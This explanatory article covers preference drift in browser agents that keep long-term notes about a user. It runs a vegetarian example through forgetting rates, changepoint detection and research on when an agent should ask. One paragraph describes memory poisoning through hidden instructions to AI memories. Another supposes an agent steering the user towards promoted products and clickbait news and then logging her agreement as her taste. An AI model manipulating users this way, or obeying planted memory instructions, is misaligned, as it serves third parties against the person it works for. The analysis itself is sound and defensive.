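# Preference drift in browser agents that learn continuously from one user

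## How a browser agent builds a picture of its user

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and buys on a user's behalf. If a user asks it to book a table for four on Friday or refill the weekly grocery order, it opens the sites, compares what they offer and fills in the forms. Two current examples run inside Google's Chrome browser. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes an extension that lets the company's AI model, Claude, read, click and navigate websites alongside the user. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a similar feature in its Gemini assistant and gives comparing products, filling a shopping cart and making restaurant reservations as typical jobs.

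An agent that remembered nothing between sessions would have to ask each time which supermarket the user shops at, what diet they follow and which newspaper they read. Developers therefore let their agents keep a profile, which is a stored record of claims about the user, usually in short written notes. An agent "learns continuously" when any session can add, change or remove notes and the next session starts with the updated profile.

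Preference drift is a change over time in what the user wants, and an agent that serves someone for years has to keep up with it. The agent can't observe preferences directly, so it has to infer them from the user's messages, clicks and purchases, which can change even when the preferences don't.

### The learning cycle

*Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a language model reads the text in its context window (the text it can take in for one request), produces an answer and keeps nothing. In a browser agent, software around the model stores and retrieves information in a repeating cycle of observe, extract, write, retrieve and act.

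A browser agent observes the user's messages and clicks, and also the content of web pages. According to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*, the assistant receives the content of the current tab by default, and on a computer the user can share up to ten open tabs. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that some of that content may be invisible to the user. The agent's input therefore mixes the user's own words with other people's from the start.

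Next the software extracts a claim. A model might derive "vegetarian" from "I don't eat meat, find me something for tonight". This is an interpretation, and the user usually hasn't asked for it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from eighty users of ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o. The system had created 96 percent of the entries without an explicit request from the user.

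The agent then adds the claim to the user's profile. Some systems store the profile in a database, while Claude's memory is a list of short files, one per topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says the software updates these files during the conversation. Agents also need to revise old notes, because notes go stale and contradict one another, but the engineering for this is weak, and a badly maintained profile can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts reversed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only appended new notes scored 0.21, as did one that replaced the earlier note with the latest, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

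When a new task arrives, the software looks for relevant notes and copies them into the context window. In *Persona2Web*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) built a version of this step with three parts. A planner decides whether the task calls for the user's history, a retriever searches that history, and a generator uses the results to infer what the user probably meant. They tested it on vague requests, such as finding a doctor in "my usual area" on "my preferred website", using a year of synthetic browsing history for each of fifty invented users. Every agent failed all of these tasks without the history, and the best success rate with it was 13 percent.

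That low figure partly reflects poor navigation by models that newer ones have since surpassed. In one configuration, OpenAI's o3 averaged about 0.65 out of 1 for finding and using the right preferences, but earned full marks on only 7 percent of the tasks. The zero is still relevant to better models, because an agent given a vague request needs the record to supply the missing details and will use whatever the record holds.

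When the agent acts on the note, it begins to affect what the user sees. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* gives the example of an assistant that uses dietary preferences to refine a restaurant search. A user whose profile contains "vegetarian" gets a different list of restaurants and picks one, and that pick becomes the next observation. Unlike the earlier observations, this one is a choice among options the agent selected. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the system's choices shape the behaviour it then learns from.

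### Notes and weights

A browser agent could learn about its user by keeping notes or by changing its model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any given text. If the agent keeps notes, the weights stay the same. Every customer uses the same model, and the software gives them different treatment by putting different text in front of it. Users can read the notes and delete any they disagree with. If the agent instead learned by changing its weights, the same evidence would be spread across billions of numbers, and users could not find and delete a single entry such as "vegetarian".

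Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT all build their personal memory from notes, summaries and searches of past chats. None of their makers describes a private set of weights for each customer, but conversations can still change the weights that all users share. Google trains its generative models on saved activity while the "Keep activity" setting is on, and OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts while "Improve the model for everyone" is on. A remark about dinner can therefore end up both in a note that affects one user and in the training data for a later model that affects all users. Deleting the note does not change a model already trained on the remark.

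### What current products keep

The entries below come from the three companies' help pages as of late 2026. Those for Claude are from Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

| | Gemini | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system keeps | Saved instructions, insights from past chats, and activity that includes information from visited sites | Short topic files, written during chats and tasks | Saved memories, plus a continually updated summary that can draw on chats, files and connected apps |
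| For how long | Activity for 18 months by default (the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit); instructions until the user deletes them | Notes outlast the chat they came from; the user can delete them at any time | Saved memories outlast the chat they came from; the summary changes as the user's context changes |
| What the user can see | A memory summary, open to editing | Every topic file, open to editing | A high-level summary that may omit details, and a partial list of sources under some answers |
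| What deletion leaves behind | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years | After deletion of a chat, the notes made from it | After deletion of a chat, any saved memory made from it; after deletion of a saved memory, logs for up to 30 days |

Browser agents differ in how much they use these memories. Google limits personalisation from a user's other Google apps to adults in Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States, according to *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience*. The side panel of Anthropic's Chrome extension now runs the same sessions as Cowork, the company's agent for longer tasks, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Cowork shares one memory with ordinary chat whenever it runs in the cloud, so something a person mentions in a chat on Monday can affect what the agent does in the browser on Tuesday.

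OpenAI has closed its dedicated browser, Atlas, and moved browsing to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that Atlas no longer receives updates. The extension follows the memory setting of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI stores browsing activity only when it becomes part of a task, for instance as page text or a screenshot.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* clearly explains how the Atlas browser turned browsing into notes about its user. It says that OpenAI's servers summarised the pages a user visited, deleted the page contents immediately afterwards and deleted the summaries within seven days. The "browser memory" drawn from those summaries was kept. One sample memory describes a user who is collecting ideas for vegetarian autumn dinners. That is a claim about what she read, but an agent that shops for groceries would need to know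 what she eats, and the page that could have shown this is gone within the week.

Gaps in an agent's picture of its user are common, and some are deliberate. By default, Claude stores nothing about health or religious belief, and Anthropic counts a gluten allergy as sensitive. This protection is sensible, but it means an agent may record a habit without the reason for it. Changes to stored memories are also hard to trace. OpenAI offers a version history for saved memories on some plans, while on its business plans Anthropic does not log a member's edits to individual notes.

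### What can drift

From here on, "preference" means something the user wants, even if she has never said so or acted on it. A note in the profile is a claim about a preference, and the two can differ. If a user gives up vegetarianism but the profile still lists her as vegetarian, her preference has drifted and the profile has not. Profile drift is a change in the profile alone, as when the note changes but the user keeps eating as before.

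A passing preference belongs to one session, mood or occasion, like a craving for soup during a cold. A contextual preference lasts but applies only in some situations. For example, a person may want short answers at work and long ones at home for years. The scope of a remembered preference or instruction is the set of situations in which it is meant to apply. A note's provenance is the record of where its evidence came from, whether the user, a web page, a tool or the agent. A two-word note usually leaves out both scope and provenance.

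### One log, five explanations

Suppose a user named Ruth has an agent that orders her groceries and picks her morning news. In January she tells it to always give her vegetarian recipes, an example instruction from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The agent writes "vegetarian" in her profile. At the end of March, she opens the profile and finds that "likes meat" has replaced it, with no date or source. The only record she can check is the log for March, which has the same four fields that Kim and colleagues chose for their browsing histories.

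| Time | Type | Object | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 March | Web visit | Recipe for braised short ribs | Recipe site |
| Thursday 5 March | Web visit | Column, "Why I eat meat again" | News site |
| Saturday 7 March | Purchase | Beef short ribs, 1 kg | Supermarket |
| Saturday 14 March | Purchase | Chicken thighs, 600 g | Supermarket |

The format has no field for why anything happened, and none for whether Ruth or her agent made the click.

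Perhaps Ruth changed her mind. She had been thinking about it since Christmas, looked up a dish she used to love, read a column by someone who had made the same choice, and bought the meat. If so, the agent's new note records the change correctly.

Ruth may have bought meat to cook for her brother during a two-week visit. That would be a passing want, and the agent's note "likes meat" would be wrong once he left. The purchases could equally reflect a contextual want: her father now comes to lunch every Saturday and expects a roast. Ruth eats no meat in either case. She meant to make the purchases, but the note doesn't record who they were for or when they apply.

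Ruth may also have done nothing more than open the recipe for the polenta served under the ribs. Below it a reader had commented, "I love meat and this is the best thing I've cooked all year", and the software that extracts claims took the sentence for hers. With that note stored, the agent chose the column for her Thursday news and put meat in her next two baskets. As a safeguard, Anthropic has Claude ask before making a purchase, and Google may have the user finalise a payment herself. But Ruth approved both baskets, of forty items each, without reading every line, and gave the meat to a neighbour. The agent stored this comment by accident, but planting such text on purpose is called memory poisoning. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Microsoft's researchers found 31 companies doing this by hiding instructions to AI memories behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

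Ruth may have been influenced by what she read online. On Monday she didn't want meat. A meat producer had paid for the column, which made alarming claims about plant protein, and the recipe page offered a discount on ribs that expired at midnight. She did want the ribs when she ordered them, but people with something to sell had prompted that want, and she may change her mind after talking to her doctor.

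The agent may instead have steered Ruth by choosing both pages. In that case, it suggested the ribs because the supermarket was promoting them, then put a story about giving up vegetarianism at the top of her news because such stories get a lot of clicks. Ruth went along with both, and the agent recorded her agreement as something it had learned about her taste. Ordinary products have the links this would require. For example, Microsoft lets conversations with its Copilot assistant influence what a user sees on its news service, MSN.

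Ruth's preference may really have drifted if she changed her mind unprompted, or if a page or the agent changed it for her, though she might not welcome all three changes equally if she knew what caused them. If the agent picked up the change from a visiting brother or a stranger's comment, only its profile of her has drifted. In that case, keeping "likes meat" would fill her fridge with food she won't eat. But if her preference did change, restoring "vegetarian" would override a decision she may have thought about for months.

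More entries of the same kind won't help determine which explanation is true. The note now reads "likes meat", so the agent will keep putting meat in the basket. As long as Ruth keeps approving baskets without reading them, April's log will look much the same either way.

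## Telling lasting preferences from passing ones

To work out whether Ruth eats meat again, an agent has to judge how much each entry in her log shows about what she wants, and how quickly new entries should outweigh old ones. If it gets either wrong, it can mistake entries from her brother's visit for a change in her diet.

### Why behaviour is weak evidence

A click depends on the options on the screen and their arrangement as well as on the person. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) asked 370 people in the United States to pick one article out of ten on each of four political topics, and shuffled the order for every participant. Articles at the top of the list received 17.8 percent of the clicks and those at the bottom 7.8 percent. Some participants also saw a randomly assigned number of likes beside each article. Articles with the highest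 numbers received 21 percent of the clicks and those with the lowest 7.2 percent. These random numbers predicted clicks better than the political leanings of reader and article did, so a profile built from the clicks would have recorded a good deal of noise as preference.

Shopping has the same problem. Ruth may buy ribs because they are half price, take the first yoghurt on the page because she is late, or reorder a coffee because it was in last week's basket, though she stopped enjoying it years ago. Her brother may borrow her laptop to look for a butcher, and the log would attribute his search to her too. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026), a study of accounts designed for sharing, is part of the research on how couples and households use one another's devices.

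Time spent on a page is also an unclear sign of preference. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer et al., 2026) studies YouTube Shorts, where the same watch time can come from enjoyment, passive viewing or inattention, and also depends on the video's length. One part of its model estimates how much of a video this long someone with the user's habits would watch in this kind of session. The other part predicts only the remainder, which the system treats as the sign of liking. In live tests, the change raised a main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 percent. A browser agent could apply the same correction to clicks. If Ruth opens the top story every morning, her click on today's top story should barely change her profile.

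Such inferences can be far from what people say when asked directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys that asked viewers how well a video matched their interests. The company's earlier rules for identifying interests had a precision of 48.3 percent when measured against the answers, so they were wrong slightly more often than right.

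### What each kind of evidence shows

Researchers usually separate explicit from implicit feedback. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) defines explicit feedback as direct input about preferences, such as a rating or an answer to a question, and implicit feedback as any interaction from which a system can infer them. The two can overlap in practice, since a person may save a recipe specifically to see more like it. A browser agent can draw on at least five kinds of evidence.

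| Evidence | What it shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement ("I'm vegetarian") | What the user wants the agent to believe, sometimes with a reason or a limit | It is out of date, or she meant it for one occasion |
| Correction ("take the meat out") | That a particular action was wrong | The action was wrong only this time |
| Purchase | That someone agreed to pay for the item | A guest, a gift, a discount or an unread basket |
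| Dwell time | That the page stayed open | Difficulty, annoyance or a phone call |
| Click | That the user picked this item over others on the screen | Position, popularity, a slip or another person |

Evidence from news and video recommendation supports ranking users' statements among the strongest signals of preference. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reviews earlier work in which likes tracked satisfaction better than clicks did, and questionnaires tracked it better than any kind of behaviour. However, people answer questionnaires far less often than they click.

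Users' statements about their interests are also incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with the articles they opened. For 77 percent of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. When the researchers shuffled the stated interests among users, the match was still 62 percent, so using each reader's own statements raised it by only 15 percentage points. The full sets of stated and clicked categories overlapped little. On average, 23 percent of the categories that appeared in either set appeared in both.

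What people say they want sometimes directly conflicts with what they do. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) showed young adults a mock feed of eight posts and counted the posts they engaged with. It then gave each participant coins to divide among the kinds of content they wanted to see. Participants were counted as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none. Averaging the two measures would misrepresent both what caught their attention and what they asked for.

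Corrections are valuable because they concern something the agent did, but an agent can easily store one and then fail to retrieve it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested personal agents on four simulated users who revealed their wishes only by reacting to the agent. One user objected to a reminder he hadn't asked for. All four memory systems stored the objection. Three searched their memory for text resembling the new request and found records of past events but not the objection. With these three, the agent again chose to contact him unprompted. The fourth gave the model its whole memory file, and the model made the right choice.

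A purchase is stronger evidence of a preference than a click because it costs money, but the user may be buying for someone else. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gift for a friend reveals little about the buyer's own taste. An agent can account for differences in the strength of evidence by weighting each observation, for instance so that one correction moves its estimate of a preference as far as ten clicks.

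Wording can help catch a passing want before it enters the profile. The filter in *MemBubble* (2026) keeps only "clear and stable" preferences. It excludes notes about a momentary mood or physical state, and requests that apply only to a text the user wants translated or summarized. The filter would exclude "craving soup today", but it can't help with Ruth's ribs, because a purchase has no wording to inspect.

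### Forgetting at a fixed rate

Exponential forgetting is the simplest way to let new evidence replace old. The agent keeps one number, the share of Ruth's orders it expects to be vegetarian, and updates it every day:

new estimate = b × old estimate + (1 − b) × today's evidence

Today's evidence is 1 for a vegetarian order and 0 for a meat order. The constant b sets how quickly old observations lose weight. Engineers often set b by choosing a half-life h, the number of days after which an observation counts half as much, which gives b = 2^(−1/h). One meat order can lower the estimate by at most about 1 percentage point with a half-life of 60 days, and by up to 21 points with a half-life of 3 days.

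In a simpler version of Ruth's case, she has ordered vegetarian food every day for six months, and the estimate is 100 percent vegetarian. Then relatives come to stay and she orders meat for 14 days. Each day multiplies the estimate by b, so it is 2^(−14/h) when the visit ends. That is about 85 percent with a 60-day half-life and about 4 percent with a 3-day half-life. The 60-day estimate is right about Ruth's diet, but it would not have helped an agent feed her guests. An agent using the 3-day estimate would have ordered meat for them, but would have kept ordering it for about three days after they left.

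Now suppose Ruth has given up vegetarianism for good. Her orders over the first 14 days are the same as before, and so are both estimates, but this time the fast one is right. The slow one takes 60 days to reach 50 percent.

| Half-life | Vegetarian share after 14 days of meat | Days to reach 50% if the change is permanent | Days to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4% | 3 | 10 |
| 14 days | 50% | 14 | 47 |
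| 30 days | 72% | 30 | 100 |
| 60 days | 85% | 60 | 199 |

No single rate works for both cases. If the agent treats Ruth as vegetarian whenever the estimate is above 50 percent, it needs a half-life of more than 14 days to keep the visit from changing how it classifies her. It will then take more than 14 days to recognize a permanent change.

The method also assumes that evidence becomes less relevant with age alone, and that all preferences age at the same speed. If the weights shrink as days pass, an allergy the user mentioned once will fade even though nothing has contradicted it. Fast estimates are less reliable when evidence is sparse. If Ruth orders once a week and the agent discounts older evidence by seven days at each order, a single order for a dinner party lowers the 3-day estimate from 100 to 20 percent.

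### Keeping a fast and a slow estimate

Since each rate is right in one of the two cases, several recent systems keep both. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) describes a system that tracks five features of conversational style, including tone, length and formality. Its fast estimate is a plain average over the last few turns (a sliding window), and its slow estimate is an exponential average like the one above. The system mixes the two into one value, which it adds to the model's instructions in words such as "brief" or "humorous". It also divides the gap between the two estimates by the usual amount of variation, and treats the result as a change in preference when it passes a threshold.

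Sun and colleagues attached this component to four existing memory systems and asked a small language model about the timing of events in long conversations. The full versions scored between 15.6 and 22.4 on a combined measure of text overlap. Removing the fast estimate lowered the score by 4.3 to 7.0 points, and removing the slow one lowered it by 4.2 to 8.3. Both estimates therefore helped the model answer questions about past conversations, but that task is quite different from buying the groceries a user wants.

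Their demonstration also shows how a system can mistake a change of context for a change in preference. A user asks for something funny, then announces a serious task and wants detail, and the system registers a shift in preference within one turn. The reply improves, but someone who likes jokes on a break and detail at work has two preferences that depend on context, and neither has changed.

After 14 days of meat, the gap between Ruth's fast and slow estimates is 81 points, whether the cause is a visit or a new diet. Averaging the two gives about 45 percent vegetarian, which is wrong both for the household with guests and for Ruth alone. It would be better to keep the estimates separate, using the fast one to fill this week's basket and the slow one for the lasting note. A week later, the gap helps tell the two causes apart, because it has shrunk to about 5 points if the relatives have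 gone home but is still 78 if Ruth has changed her diet.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes VARS, a system that uses a similar division. VARS stores preferences as short notes and represents each user by two vectors (lists of numbers), which influence which notes it retrieves for a request. The long-term vector never resets, while the short-term vector starts each session at zero and shrinks by a fixed fraction at each turn. VARS scores the user's response to each reply by its keywords ("thanks" counts in favour, "redo" against), then moves both vectors towards or away from the notes it has just used.

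Hao and colleagues tested VARS on maths and coding with 60 simulated users, each over 60 sessions. It completed 55.2 percent of the tasks, against 54.4 percent for an agent that wrote itself a summary after each session, a difference that could easily be chance. VARS reduced effort more clearly; 26.4 percent of its sessions ran out of turns, against 28.8 percent for the other agent, and users had to write about 7 percent less. In a smaller test of 150 sessions, the success rate was 74.0 percent with both vectors, 72.7 with only the short-term one, 71.3 with only the long-term one and 70.0 with neither, so the best and worst results were only six sessions apart.

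These users' preferences stayed the same throughout, so the results show how stable preferences are learned but don't test drift. A session is also a poor measure of how long an occasion lasts. Ruth shops in separate sessions over the 14-day visit, and the short-term vector would lose the information about her guests at the end of each one.

### Gradual and abrupt change

Drift can also be slow. Ruth might eat a little more meat each month without deciding to. Exponential forgetting suits this kind of change because there is no single moment of change to detect, but the estimate lags behind. If her vegetarian share falls by one percentage point a week, the 60-day estimate settles about 12 points too high. The 3-day estimate lags by only half a point on average, but it swings so widely after each meal that the trend is hard to see.

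An agent that stores notes needs some way to forget outdated ones. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one user's changing food preferences through 20 tasks and compares two kinds of memory. In one, a language model keeps a consolidated summary of the user. The other searches past records for text similar to the current request and cannot rank outdated records lower. Reward over the 20 tasks was 0.18 higher with the summary, mainly because the search failed to retrieve stored preferences.

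For abrupt change there is a more direct method. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, estimate how long the current pattern has lasted, which they call the run length. The user of the method supplies a model of the data within a run, for example that Ruth orders vegetarian food with some fixed probability, and a hazard rate, which is the chance that the run ends on any given day. Then, for each new order, the algorithm does the following:

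1. For every possible run length, it calculates how probable today's order is, given only the orders since that run began.
2. It multiplies this by the current probability of that run length and by one minus the hazard rate. The result is the probability that the run continues and is now a day longer.
3. It multiplies by the hazard rate instead and adds up the results for all run lengths. The sum is the probability that a change has occurred and the run length is back to zero.
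4. It scales these probabilities so that they add up to one, and forecasts the next order by averaging the forecasts for all run lengths, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000, or roughly one change of diet every three years, and that every vegetarian share is equally likely at the start of a run. After 180 vegetarian orders, a meat order has a probability of 1 in 182 under the old run and 1 in 2 under a new one. After the first meat order, the odds are still 11 to 1 against a change that day. After the second, they are more than 5 to 1 in favour, and after the third, more than 250 to 1. If Ruth has changed her diet, the agent catches up within two or three days, whereas a 60-day half-life would take two months.

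If relatives are visiting, the algorithm reacts in the same way. By day 14 it gives the next order a 94 percent chance of containing meat. When the guests leave, Ruth has to place five vegetarian orders before the odds favour a second change. This delay occurs because the algorithm assumes, as Adams and MacKay state, that the pattern after a changepoint is independent of the pattern before it. Once it has placed a changepoint after six months of vegetarian orders, it therefore ignores those orders when predicting the next one.

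It makes other assumptions that shopping often breaks. It assumes that orders within a run are independent, but a Sunday roast makes leftovers likely on Monday. It also assumes that changes are sudden, so it represents a gradual change as a series of steps. Someone must also choose the hazard rate, which determines the expected gap between changes. Adams and MacKay set this gap at 250 observations for oil-well measurements and share prices, and at 1,000 for mining disasters. An agent has little basis for choosing a number when it has observed a person for six months and never seen their preferences change.

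### Recurring change

Some changes are temporary but recur. Ruth's relatives may visit every December, and another user may give up meat each year for Lent. Exponential forgetting erodes what the agent learned last time, and the method of Adams and MacKay starts from nothing at every change. With either method, the agent would have to relearn the December pattern every year.

To recognise a returning preference, the agent has to keep the old one. Lu and colleagues give each note a status, so a note replaced by a newer preference stays in the store, marked "superseded". *TransMem* (2026) stores the update itself as a record, next to the ordinary facts. For Ruth, such records could show that her orders switched from vegetarian to meat on one date and back 14 days later. When meat next appeared in the basket, the agent could compare the new orders with the earlier episode before it changed its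 record of her diet. The first visit will still look like a new diet because there is no earlier episode to compare it with, and a yearly pattern takes at least two years to show.

### Context-dependent change

A contextual preference can look like drift when only the user's situation changes. If the only meat Ruth orders is for her father's Saturday lunch, six of her seven orders each week are vegetarian, or 86 percent. That is almost the same as the 85 percent left by the relatives' visit, but this pattern is lasting, and the 60-day estimate will stay close to 86 percent for years. An agent that acted on "mostly vegetarian" would leave out the Saturday roast.

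The remedy is to keep a separate estimate for each situation. *Orion*, by Hu, Ge and colleagues, describes a shopping agent that keeps one general profile per user and smaller profiles for groups of products. If the user asks for a camera, the agent retrieves the small profile closest to that request and adds the dislikes from the general profile. In tests based on the histories of 1,000 Amazon reviewers, the agent's result accuracy averaged 44.3 percent across product search, recommendation and review writing. Accuracy was 30.8 percent with a single profile per user and 31.6 percent when the agent kept the small profiles but could not revise its view of the user during a session, so separating situations and keeping up with recent evidence mattered about equally.

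Splitting the record leaves less evidence in each part. Orion makes no small profiles for users with 15 or fewer past interactions. Dividing by product group is also wrong for Ruth, because ribs belong to the same group whoever eats them. The general dislikes could also do harm, since "avoids meat" would apply to every order, including her father's lunch.

Lu and colleagues instead describe situations in words. In their system, HabitusMem, every note has a claim, its evidence, its scope and its status. In one example, a user wants vegetarian food only when eating with a partner, so the software doesn't use that note when ordering for one person. The extra fields raised accuracy by between 1 and 2 percentage points on a test of 5,000 questions, compared with plain notes trained on the same examples.

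An agent can still act wrongly when its notes about a preference are correct. Lu and colleagues wrote ten test cases in which the user had a preference only when with a partner and was now alone. The notes recorded this limit in all ten cases. With the same kind of notes, an agent built on the Qwen model answered all ten correctly, but one built on DeepSeek answered only two correctly.

Li and colleagues found that a memory file helped agents follow changes in a user's preferences but made them worse at keeping work and home preferences apart. Their simulated users had separate preferences for work and private life about how the agent should behave, such as whether it should ask before acting, and changed some of them during four months. Agents with the file chose correctly both before and after a change 25.4 percent of the time, against 11.2 percent for agents with no memory. But where a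 user wanted different things at work and at home, agents with the file got both right only 14.4 percent of the time, against 21.8 percent without it. In 26.9 percent of these pairs, the agent applied the preference from one setting in the other. One user had asked it, in a private conversation, to handle one task at a time. The software saved this as a general rule, so the agent followed it at work too, where he wanted his tasks organised together. When given the right preference for the situation, agents chose correctly at least 98 percent of the time on both measures, so most errors came from what the memory supplied to the model.

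Ruth's agent could avoid much of this if it had evidence of who the food was for. A calendar entry for the visit, or a message about cooking for six, would let it file the meat orders under "guests" from the first day and leave its estimate of her own diet unchanged. Without such evidence, no forgetting rate or changepoint method can tell the visit from a new diet before day 15, but the agent could find out by asking Ruth a one-line question.

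## When to ask instead of acting on memory

Ruth can answer a question in a few seconds, but an agent that asked about all forty items in her basket would save her no work. Each time a stored preference is relevant to a task, the agent has to decide whether that preference is reliable enough to use without checking with her.

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five ways an agent can respond: act on the stored preference, ask an open question, confirm that the preference still holds, offer options without choosing between them, or revise the preference. The right choice depends on the evidence for the preference. A preference is "established" if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, "uncertain" if the evidence is partial or ambiguous, and "revised" if newer evidence has replaced it.

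To find out what people want in each case, the researchers had three annotators choose their preferred reply in each of 500 dialogues in five languages. The table gives the share of choices for each kind of reply, with examples for Ruth.

| Response | Example | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | "I've ordered the vegetable lasagne." | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask | "What would you like to eat this week?" | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
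| Confirm | "Are you still vegetarian?" | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options | "I can get the lasagne or a roast chicken." | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Revise | "You eat meat again, so I've changed your profile." | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Annotators rarely wanted the agent to ask about an established preference, so needless questions count as errors too. When the evidence was uncertain, fewer than one in ten wanted the agent to act on the old preference, and the rest split almost evenly between asking, confirming and offering options. These were replies in a conversation, where offering options takes only one more sentence. A shopping agent has less freedom because it has to choose one product, such as lasagne or chicken, before checkout.

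### Why an outdated note is the hard case

A request for "something for dinner" is plainly ambiguous when the profile has no information about Ruth's diet, so the agent has a reason to ask. If the profile contains "vegetarian", the request looks clear, and it will still look clear after Ruth has started eating meat, because the note hasn't changed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent in this position "confidently wrong".

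The agent's own orders can also hide the error, as they could in Ruth's April log. A changepoint method would detect a run of meat orders, but Ruth would have to place them herself.

Liang and colleagues designed a system called PAHF, after the title of their paper, which learns both before and after it acts:

1. The agent searches its notes about the user. If the instruction is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks a question and saves the answer.
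2. It carries out the task, using the instruction, the notes and any answer.
3. If the user objects to the result, a language model checks whether the objection contains personal information. If it does, the software finds the most similar note and rewrites it, or adds a new note if none is similar enough.

In one example, the agent asks a user named Kate what she likes to drink and learns that she likes Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and when the agent brings Coke, she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. Later she switches from tea to coffee, and the agent finds out only because she objects to the tea. The agent has no reason to ask either time, since its notes seem to contain the answer.

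### Testing an agent before and after a change

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on simulated users. Forty of them gave an agent household tasks, such as fetching a favourite drink or putting something on the right shelf, and twenty asked it to buy products such as televisions and headphones. Each household user set 30 tasks per phase and each shopper 45. The agent could ask at most one question per task. The test had four phases:

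1. The agent starts with an empty memory and learns from answers and corrections.
2. It gets new tasks from the same users with no feedback, so its score depends on what it has stored.
3. The tasks from phase 1 return, but the users' preferences have changed. The agent can again learn from feedback.
4. It gets new tasks under the changed preferences, again with no feedback.

The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly by the full system and by agents that could only ask, could only receive corrections, or had no memory.

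| Agent | Household, phase 2 | Household, phase 4 | Shopping, phase 2 | Shopping, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The household scores of 67.9 and 70.5 percent are from phase 2, as the paper's tables and the project page for *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* confirm. Liang and colleagues mistakenly assign them to phase 4 once in their discussion of these results.

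In the household test, the agent that could learn only by asking questions did worse after preferences changed than an agent with no memory. It had stopped asking because its notes seemed to answer every question. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-4.1 raised the full system's phase 4 score from 68.8 to 78.8 percent, but the question-only agent's score stayed at about 35 percent.

The shopping results are less clear, since the agent that could only ask improved from 34.4 to 56.0 percent after the change. Each product had several features and the agent could ask only one question per task, so its notes may have had enough gaps to keep it asking.

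Corrections alone did almost as well as the full system in the household test, and after the change the difference was within the margin of error. Asking helped mainly by reducing the agent's mistakes while it was learning. A real user would encounter those mistakes, but the results for Phases 2 and 4 don't include them.

The test makes drift unusually easy to learn from. Household preferences reverse completely, so someone who wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wants an energy drink. The simulated users also explain the change, as when one objects to the tea by saying she used to prefer it but now prefers coffee. Ruth might take the tofu out of the basket without explaining why, which could mean that she eats meat again or already has tofu in the fridge. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no method for handling mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

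### How many mistakes to expect

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected number of mistakes for an agent that both asks and learns from corrections:

O(K + γT·m^(−k))

The O means the formula gives the number of mistakes only up to a constant factor. T is the number of tasks, and K is the number of times the user's preferences change. γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that are ambiguous given what the agent knows. The agent asks k questions on each of these tasks, and each question has m possible answers.

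The first term, K, counts mistakes on tasks that look clear. After a preference changes, the agent acts on the old one once, the user corrects it, and the agent makes no more such mistakes until the next change. The second term counts mistakes on the γT ambiguous tasks. Each question divides the chance of a wrong action by at least m, so k questions reduce it to at most m^(−k).

Suppose an agent does 300 tasks for a user whose preferences change four times, a fifth of the tasks are ambiguous, and each question has four possible answers. Ignoring the constant factor, the formula gives these totals:

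| Questions per ambiguous task | Questions in total | Mistakes on ambiguous tasks | Mistakes after changes | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| 2 | 120 | 3.75 | 4 | about 8 |
| 3 | 180 | 0.94 | 4 | about 5 |

The first 60 questions prevent 45 mistakes, the next 60 prevent about 11, and the 60 after that prevent about 3. If a question annoys the user even a fifth as much as a mistake, asking a second question on every ambiguous task isn't worth it.

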